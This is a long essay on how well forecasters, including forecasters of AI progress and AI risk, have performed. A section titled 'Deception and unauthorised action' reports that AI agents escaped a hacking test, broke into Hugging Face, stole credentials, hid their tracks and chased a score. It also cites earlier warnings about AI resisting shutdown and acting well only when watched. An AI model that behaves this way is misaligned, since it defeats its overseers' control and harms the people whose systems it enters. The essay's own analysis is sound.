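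Luu had written nearly all of his review before he read Tetlock's conclusions, so their agreement about big ideas carries some weight. Luu's findings about the good habits of accurate forecasters are weaker, because he selected those forecasters for their accuracy. Caplan has a perfect record, but he mostly takes the safe side of a bet, so his method can't predict a great change until it is already very likely.

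Expertise seemed to help Luu's forecasters but not Tetlock's. Luu suggests that Tetlock's experts were mostly answering questions outside their own fields, but that can't be the whole explanation if they did no better inside them. He also suggests, more convincingly, that whether computers will keep getting smaller is an easier question than whether a particular government will fall, and that an engineer has better information about it than the public does.

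Luu also took a quick look at well-known pessimists, including Ehrlich, and thought they had been no more accurate than the optimists. Many had made predictions too vague to score, and the rest tended to predict collapses that didn't happen. He calls this check informal, and he didn't choose the pessimists from a list.

### A tournament on the end of humanity

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics directly about human extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger of engineered diseases, describes the main stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with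 other experts. The organisers then merged the groups, and everyone debated and forecast again. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 3%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when later events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

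The choice of participants may explain some of the gap. People who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters earned their title on short-term questions, where predicting little change is usually right. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields.

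Very small probabilities are also hard to express. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. People who regularly work with probabilities should be less sensitive to the format, but nobody had tested by how much.

### Scoring the short-term questions

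By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened on four tests.

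| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts came closer, but all four results reflect the same surge in the ability of language models, so they are not independent successes. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster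 progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

As in Tetlock's earlier study, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

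For every risk the institute examined, participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risk. So neither sceptics nor people who fear AI can claim that the best forecasters in the tournament shared their view. But luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions, which could hide a modest correlation. More questions will have answers in 2030.

### From months to decades

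Even if there were a clear link, the questions that forecasters have practised on would still differ greatly from the ones that matter most here. In the tournament of 2011 to 2015, where Tetlock's team identified the first superforecasters, the questions were mostly about events between a month and a year ahead. According to AI Impacts, the tournament's organisers chose questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. Forecasters who excel at these have shown that they can tell 30% from 60% over several months, but not that they can tell 0.38% from 3% over most of a century.

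In a passage that Luu quotes, Tetlock says that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out, and that he knows of no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious statements and lucky hits. LeCompte reports a more hopeful result, that people who did better on Tetlock's short-term questions also did better on his long-term ones. But the study lasted less than twenty years, so it can't show whether that skill would extend to forecasts eighty years ahead.

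Another difference is that people who forecast extinction won't get prompt feedback. Gardner and Tetlock point out that weather forecasters, who soon find out whether they were right, are among the best-calibrated professionals anyone has studied. Extinction forecasters would learn very little from humanity's survival. Suppose someone today considers 0.38% and 3% equally credible estimates of the risk from AI. If humanity is still here in 2100, they should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50% to only 50.7%.

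### Judging forecasts that nobody can score in time

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose several ways to learn about a long-range forecast before its date arrives. The simplest is to ask about several early signs. Someone worried that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2040 would look for events in the next few years that should be more likely if he is right. Each sign should add information that the others don't, because three signs that always appear together are little more informative than one.

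A more ambitious version arranges the signs in a tree. Forecasters estimate the chance of an early event *A*, then the chance of the disaster *X* if *A* happens and if it doesn't. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the proposed measure of a good question is:

Evidence ratio = |mean *p*(*X* if *A*) − mean *p*(*X* if not *A*)| / average spread of the estimates within each branch

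Suppose forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% on average if AI passes a hard programming test by 2030, and at 2% if it doesn't. If the estimates in each case have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the ratio of the 10-point difference to the standard deviation is 2. The ratio would be near zero for a question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the baseball championship, because the answer shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the AI risk. The ratio measures how much forecasters think an event matters, and they may all be wrong.

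Trees can also confuse the people who use them. In one exercise for his earlier study, Tetlock asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as many detailed scenarios. The scenarios' probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 158%, and the foxes' total was 209%. When the foxes had to adjust their figures to add up to 100%, they were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Karger and colleagues know about this problem and propose training and consistency checks, which the best forecasters may need most.

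Their main proposal is reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide very accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The predictions can be scored within days, even if the question concerns 2100 or what a policy would have achieved. If the teams can't collude and each expects the other to look for the truth, each does best by looking for the truth too. In an earlier experiment, forecasts made this way were often as accurate as forecasts scored against real events. But that experiment had to use questions with known answers, and two teams can agree because they share a mistake. In 2022 the superforecasters' median forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad was far off, and a second team of superforecasters would probably have predicted that median quite well.

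Karger and colleagues also wanted tournaments to reward explanations that move other people's forecasts in the right direction. The 2022 tournament tested this idea, and hardly anybody changed their forecasts of the long-term risks.

A logarithmic score has been proposed as a replacement for the Brier score for rare events. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so zero is perfect and lower is worse. Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, look similarly bad, but their logarithmic scores are −3.8 and −2.5. A forecaster who had called the result impossible would score minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset, so the rule strongly discourages people from rounding a small risk down to zero.

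Karger and colleagues oppose punishing forecasters more for underestimating a catastrophe than for overestimating it, as some people would, because this would reward exaggeration. They want forecasters to report what they believe and governments to decide afterwards how much caution the danger deserves.

They accept that accuracy falls quickly the further ahead a forecast looks, and expect the most useful people to be those who quickly revise short-range forecasts rather than those with a grand vision of the future. Looking one to five years ahead could then be enough, provided the danger is visible while there is still time to act.

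## Predictions about AI and how they have fared

Many forecasts about AI look only a few years ahead, and enough of them have reached their target dates to be checked against events. They concern how fast AI will advance, how AI systems will behave, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Only the first two can be scored so far, because no AI catastrophe has happened and most people who predict one expect it some years from now.

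### Early optimism and the radiologists

The founders of AI research expected quick success. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name, suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. Both deadlines passed without anyone coming close to building such a machine.

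Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop deep learning, made a similar mistake in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software can now match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting particular abnormalities on a scan, but American hospitals still struggle to find enough radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and interpret scans in light of a patient's history.

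In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Ehrlich said much the same about the famines he had predicted. Hinton has a better case, since software for reading scans has kept improving. Still, a medical school that had followed his advice to stop training radiologists would have made the shortage of them worse.

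### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did more than almost anyone to develop the argument that AI could kill everybody. By 2022 he was writing as though it almost certainly would. That year, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. Garfinkel, who put the existential risk from AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

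In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, to become powerful enough to destroy the planet. He guessed it would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it. He hoped superintelligent AI would come first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

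Neither technology arrived by its predicted date. The nanotechnology forecast predicted extinction only if the technology was developed. The date was wrong, but the prediction of extinction was never tested, although it is often described as having failed. Yudkowsky also worded the dates he considered most likely as guesses, so they are weaker evidence of overconfidence than flat statements would be.

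A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with a few deep insights writes a program that can improve its own code and soon overtakes humanity. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. Companies have since built enormous data centres and trained their models on much of the internet, so Hanson was closer to the truth about what AI needs. But he had also praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense that now looks like a dead end. It is still unclear whether AI will at some point improve itself very suddenly, as Yudkowsky expected.

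Garfinkel warned readers that his examples were "cherry-picked". He later explained that he had used the ones that came to mind first, and admitted that he should have said so. He also conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves, but he still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age decide that a technology will soon kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it. He defended using old examples by saying that they are less ambiguous to judge than recent ones.

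Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He argued that cautious researchers have cleaner records largely because they have made few big claims. He would follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views but discount Yudkowsky's confidence in them. As evidence, he pointed out that the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to spend money and careers, had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This shift is weak evidence if, as Garfinkel suspects, many of the movement's members were deferring to Yudkowsky.

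Garfinkel answered that an original thinker does not necessarily give good probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, gave the example of preventing an engineered disease from causing extinction, which is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 99.99% chance of doom from AI would divide the value of that work by 10,000, while a chance below 50% would reduce it by less than half. Commenters doubted that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was as high as 99.99%, but even 95% would divide the value by 20.

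Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, since somebody who was early to one important idea may have others. But it doesn't justify adopting his probabilities, which Ngo himself agreed were too high.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became known for a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says it was almost entirely right, with some exceptions: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. Alexander helped Kokotajlo write his next forecast, so he is not a neutral judge.

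That forecast was AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027, then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors knew every added detail made the story less likely, but wanted specific hypotheses. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030.

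A detailed scenario will always get something wrong, so in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of real events with the pace in theirs. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they gave each measurable prediction a score, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in AI 2027 was worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and reached $500 billion in October, so it took about six months instead of two.

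| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start on its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they put the pace at about 65%, but this figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so they first averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. This was a sensible choice, and it made their forecast look worse than a simple average of all fifteen (75%) or the median (84%) would have.

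The choice of which forecast to score was more favourable to the AI 2027 forecasters. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical AI 2027 trajectory from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. They reported both numbers. A strict scorer would use the second, because it compares progress with the forecast that readers saw.

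AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in the summer of 2026. This time it put the pace at 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Some of the improvement may come from dropping several older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts that had gone badly. One of the lowest marks was for how much AI speeds up AI research. An author told the newsletter Second Thoughts that this mark was low mostly because they now thought they had overestimated the speed-up at the start, not because it had grown so slowly.

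The scenario's predictions without numbers are harder to grade. The authors judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace, but they counted some that were already true at publication and that they called easy. They thought the early 2026 chapter, about the automation of programming, was very accurate. They called the next chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a top priority, "more of a miss".

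Kurzweil's score fell from 86% to 7% when someone else graded his predictions, which is a reason to be careful with forecasters who grade themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo published their estimates in a spreadsheet and described their worst errors, so their work is easier to check than that of Kurzweil's admirers. But they still chose the measures, the averages and the verdicts themselves.

A pace of 75% is mainly useful for estimating a new date, and does not mean that 75% of the predictions came true. If progress had continued at 65%, the period in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that events will follow the predicted path to the end, only more slowly. As with *The Limits to Growth*, the data so far mostly show growth, which many other forecasts also predicted, and AI 2027's distinctive claims are about what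 happens after programming is automated.

The summer update also states that the forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible. The forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about this, and that some of them had been assuming it while their published notes implied the opposite. The condition is reasonable for new forecasts, since a government that slows AI down shouldn't make a technical forecast wrong, but it would be unfair to apply it to the old ones.

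### Forecasts that were too slow

People who worry about AI have also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who researches when transformative AI might arrive, published a model in 2020 that gave a median date of around 2050. She was nearly right about how much companies would spend on computing, but assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The true figure was closer to 200%, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. She based the 30% figure mainly on progress on an easy image-recognition task, where most of the possible gains had already been made.

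A larger test comes from a survey of 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

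| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
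| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The best score on Cybench was 35% at the time of the survey, and it rose by 47 points when the forecasters had expected 27. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and that others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, but flaws in the test may partly explain this. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the problems its models kept failing had checks that rejected correct answers.

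The forecasters' biggest mistake was underestimating revenue. Their starting figure was outdated, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual result.

People who expected machines to overtake humans by 2030 were about as accurate in this survey as people who expected it later. As in the persuasion tournament, accuracy over a year or so is little help in judging who is right in the long run.

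Another panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, was further off. It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest-level problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by the forecasting company Good Judgment, dates the report of these forecasts to 23 February 2026. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cited results published after the survey closed and concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. Good Judgment accuses the institute of misdescribing the same report, but its complaint is about a different question, when AI will beat the best human forecasters.

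*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses a forecast, made that January, of how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. By early March the forecast already looked too low. The same author had also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. At first this prediction seemed to have failed too, but its wording left the outcome ambiguous.

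### Ed Zitron's predictions

Dan Luu, who graded the futurists, later examined the predictions of Ed Zitron, who argues that AI is a bubble and was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* found that Zitron had been wrong about nearly everything that could be checked. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, and the other two companies also grew quickly. Zitron also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot by the end of 2025 was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive deserved to be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million.

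Zitron also repeatedly claimed that AI models had stopped improving. In December 2024 he wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he wrote that the models were basically the same as a year before. These were statements about the present, so Luu did not score them as forecasts.

Luu's method is weaker here than in his study of futurists. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, then read the articles and discarded anything too vague or too obvious to score. For example, he discarded a prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu thinks almost anyone could have predicted this. Leaving it out is defensible, although it makes Zitron's average worse. Luu plainly dislikes Zitron's writing, and says his own article almost certainly contains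 errors.

None of this changes the result for Meta or Gemini, where Zitron made his predictions without qualification and the figures are far from what he predicted. According to Luu, Zitron later wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and made fewer dated predictions from then on.

Zitron's record is a problem for people who rely on him, but it doesn't discredit everyone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone could expect very fast progress and still think companies will keep AI under control.

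The economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 bets in Luu's earlier study, is a more careful doubter. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet in January 2023 that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later GPT-4 got an A. Betting against rash claims had worked for him when little changed, but AI was improving quickly.

### Forecasts that were too fast

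Many forecasts have also overestimated AI progress, and *2025 in AI predictions* collects some of them. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", which the collection marks as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, a modest penalty because he stated his uncertainty. The programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2025, but it did not. He defined AGI as a program that proves theorems as well as he does.

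These failures are compatible with the underestimates in the surveys. People have often underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how quickly it would match humans at everything. Tests measure tidy tasks with clear answers, but much of a job can remain when software does one part of it well, as Hinton's example of radiology shows.

### Deception and unauthorised action

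Some warnings about how AI would behave are older than the systems they describe. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine pursuing almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well only while it was weak or under observation. Others expected that systems trained to get a high score would find ways to get it without doing what their designers wanted. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company's model would be a good hacker by late 2025, and that in staged demonstrations it would hide evidence that it had failed a task.

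In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, they got into dozens of servers, took data and credentials, and shared information through an improvised messaging system. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) adds that they tried to erase the records of what they had done. Nobody had told them to do this. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

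This closely matches the earlier warnings. The agents went beyond their permitted limits, gained access to more resources and tried to conceal it, apparently in pursuit of a score. People who had dismissed such behaviour as science fiction were wrong. The warnings were right about the event and the mechanism, but most gave no date, so they deserve no credit for timing.

Extinction is a different and much larger event than the attack, so the attack does not confirm forecasts of it. For AI to kill everyone, systems would have to be far more capable and act in a way lethal to all of humanity, and people would have to fail to stop them. At Hugging Face, people discovered the break-in and contained it. Trotsky's forecasts had a similar structure. The war came as he had predicted, but the collapse of capitalism that he expected to follow did not.

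The attack is still some evidence that advanced AI would prove uncontrollable. Someone might have thought before July that there was a 5% chance of this. If they gave an incident of this kind a 90% chance of happening in that case and a 50% chance otherwise, the attack should raise their estimate to about 9%. Someone who thought such an incident was very unlikely unless AI was uncontrollable should raise their estimate much more, whereas someone who expected careless testing and security failures in either case should hardly change it.

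Good behaviour is even harder to score. A reader of the AI 2027 grading pointed out that benchmark results and revenue can be scored precisely, but no one can check whether a model is "aligned" (reliably has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong. If Bostrom was right that a system may behave well only while it is observed, a dangerous system could pass the same test as a safe one.

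### Forecasts that are still open

In September 2026, after a meeting at the US Capitol, Hinton said that lawmakers had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. The remark includes a rough deadline but no prediction of what will happen after it. If Congress does nothing and no disaster has occurred by late 2027, Hinton could say that it is too late to prevent one, and no one could show that he was wrong.

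Other forecasts will be easier to judge. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to fail, and proposes counting it as false if AI is clearly unable to automate AI research, fully or almost fully, by the start of July 2027. Redwood works on preventing AI from escaping human control, so its doubts about the date do not come from a lack of concern. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027.

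The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and Lifland define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The table also draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and the dates in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The forecasters define AGI differently, so their dates are not strictly comparable. The second-to-last row repeats the estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

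| Forecaster | Forecast | When it comes due |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI completes software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time (median) | End of 2026 |
| Elon Musk | AGI | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Extremely capable AI | Early 2027 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Time to put safeguards in place runs out | About September 2027 |
| *My AI Predictions for 2027* | AI is not meaningfully improving itself, and nothing particularly scary has happened | End of 2027 |
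| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder (50% chance) | Mid-2028 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by the institute | AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time (median) | 2028 |
| Experts surveyed by the institute | The same | 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI (about 50%) | 2030 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AGI (50%) | 2033 |
| Evan Hubinger | AI wipes out humanity (more than 10%) | 2036 |
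| Superforecasters surveyed by the institute | AGI (median, if it comes this century) | 2047 |

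## Whether past failures count against warnings about AI

Nobody can yet check the forecast that AI will wipe out humanity, so sceptics often judge it by what became of earlier warnings. Some say only that every prediction of doom has been wrong so far. Others try to explain why intelligent people keep making the same mistake.

### The case for discounting

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Pessimists Archive answered within days by comparing him with Paul Ehrlich, who had said that "the end" would come within 15 years. Ehrlich wrote that most of the people who would die in the greatest cataclysm in history had already been born, and Yudkowsky said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. According to Pessimists Archive,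 both men had impressed clever people, staked too much of their reputations to admit a mistake, and inspired harmful policies. Yudkowsky wanted governments to track sales of AI chips and destroy rogue data centres from the air. Pessimists Archive also argued that slowing AI down would lead to the deaths of people whom new drugs could have saved.

Most of these similarities are in manner, and someone can sound like Ehrlich and still be right. One argument is about AI itself: Yudkowsky compares fighting a superintelligence to playing chess against a very strong program. Pessimists Archive objects that chess has fixed rules and that a program can practise against itself millions of times, which nobody can do in the real world. A reader replied that this explains why computers mastered chess first, but doesn't show that they will never master messier tasks. AI has become much better at programming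 since then, so the reader's argument is stronger so far.

We can soon check Yudkowsky's remark about kindergarten, since American children conceived in 2022 will start in 2027 or 2028. But "a fair chance" is as vague as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility". If he meant a 50% chance of survival and the children survive, his squared error will be only 0.25. Pessimists Archive's forecast that history will prove Yudkowsky "just as wrong as Ehrlich" has no date.

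In a more careful account in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that popular fears of an apocalypse go through the same stages. Intellectuals begin by describing something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of the disaster happening within a decade or two, which relies on much weaker assumptions. Activists, journalists and film-makers repeat the picture without the caveats. The public waits for twenty or thirty years and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

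Landau-Taylor thinks the mistake is always the leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". He gives the example of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which assumed a path to advanced AI that she called "relatively unrealistic" but easier to analyse. He also complains that careful forecasters speak only of scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong when nothing happens. He dismisses surveys of AI researchers too, and says Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that forecasts of superintelligence are uninformative. He overstates their case, since they proposed ways to make such forecasts more informative.

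His account describes the history of *The Population Bomb* well, and it is a good reason to distrust early dates. Other writers distrust them too. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many forecasts of AGI arriving soon rest on stories and improvised models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that talk of imminent AGI has mainly made AI companies more powerful than they deserve. Yet he wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and thinks even ten or twenty years would not be much time.

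Landau-Taylor concedes that technology's power to destroy grows over time, but he adds that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to ending civilisation. That is also a forecast about timing, and he gives little argument for it. In an earlier essay, *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, he wrote that there is "no firm ground for any prediction" of when a breakthrough will come. If he is right, nobody has firm ground for saying that a breakthrough is far away either.

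### Marxism as a warning

Some sceptics compare the case for AI doom with Marxism. By the early twentieth century, Marxist theory was elaborate and consistent, and some of its predictions had come true. An educated Marxist could answer almost any objection, because theorists had spent decades refining their replies and most outsiders raised only familiar objections. Marxists could therefore keep winning arguments while being wrong about the future.

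One mistake is to treat every likely step in a long argument as certain. If an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 33% likely, even though no single step looks weak. The case for AI doom also needs several steps. Companies have to build AI much more capable than people, its goals have to conflict with ours, it has to be able to defeat us, and we have to fail to stop it in time.

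Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate a danger, because more than one route may lead to the same disaster. If two independent routes are each 33% likely, the chance of at least one is 55%. A critic can also make almost any event seem improbable by dividing the path to it into enough steps.

Perone's *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017) applies Karl Popper's criticism of Marxist prophecy to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. Perone objects less to their predictions than to their claim that the predictions are scientific. He quotes Popper's remark that prophets run little risk of being exposed as charlatans, since they can always retreat to less sweeping predictions.

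Popper's argument about future knowledge is a serious problem for anyone who predicts when superintelligence will arrive, because the date depends on discoveries nobody has made. The problem is equally serious for people who are sure it will never arrive. Popper did allow conditional predictions, and Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made one in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

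### Trotsky and the people who warn about AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between Trotsky himself and people who warn about AI, so critics have not tested the one in the table. *A techno-pessimist manifesto* comes closest with the joke "One can easily see Trotsky at Burning Man", but it mocks technology optimists.

| | Trotsky | People who warn that AI could kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
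| Theory | Capitalism is dying, which leads to war, and war leads to revolution | Developers can't reliably control an AI's goals, and a much more capable AI with other goals would defeat us |
| Confidence | Often "inevitable" | From a few per cent to near-certainty |
| Dates | Often within ten years | Often within ten years, though Yudkowsky avoids dates |
| Early successes | The war and Stalin's pact with Hitler | Deception and unauthorised hacking by AI systems |
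| Possible outcomes | Socialism or totalitarian decline | For Yudkowsky, a solution before superintelligence arrives or extinction |
| Attitude to the event | He worked for the revolution | They want to prevent the disaster |
| What has to be predicted | What millions of people will do | Partly what machines will do, which researchers can test |

The most useful similarity is in the row on possible outcomes. Trotsky left out prosperous capitalist democracy, which is what Western Europe got. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticise Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving no room for "muddling through". Muddling through could mean decades in which AI systems cause serious accidents and crimes while people keep fixing the systems. Nobody knows how likely that is, but anyone who leaves it out will overestimate the chances of the other outcomes.

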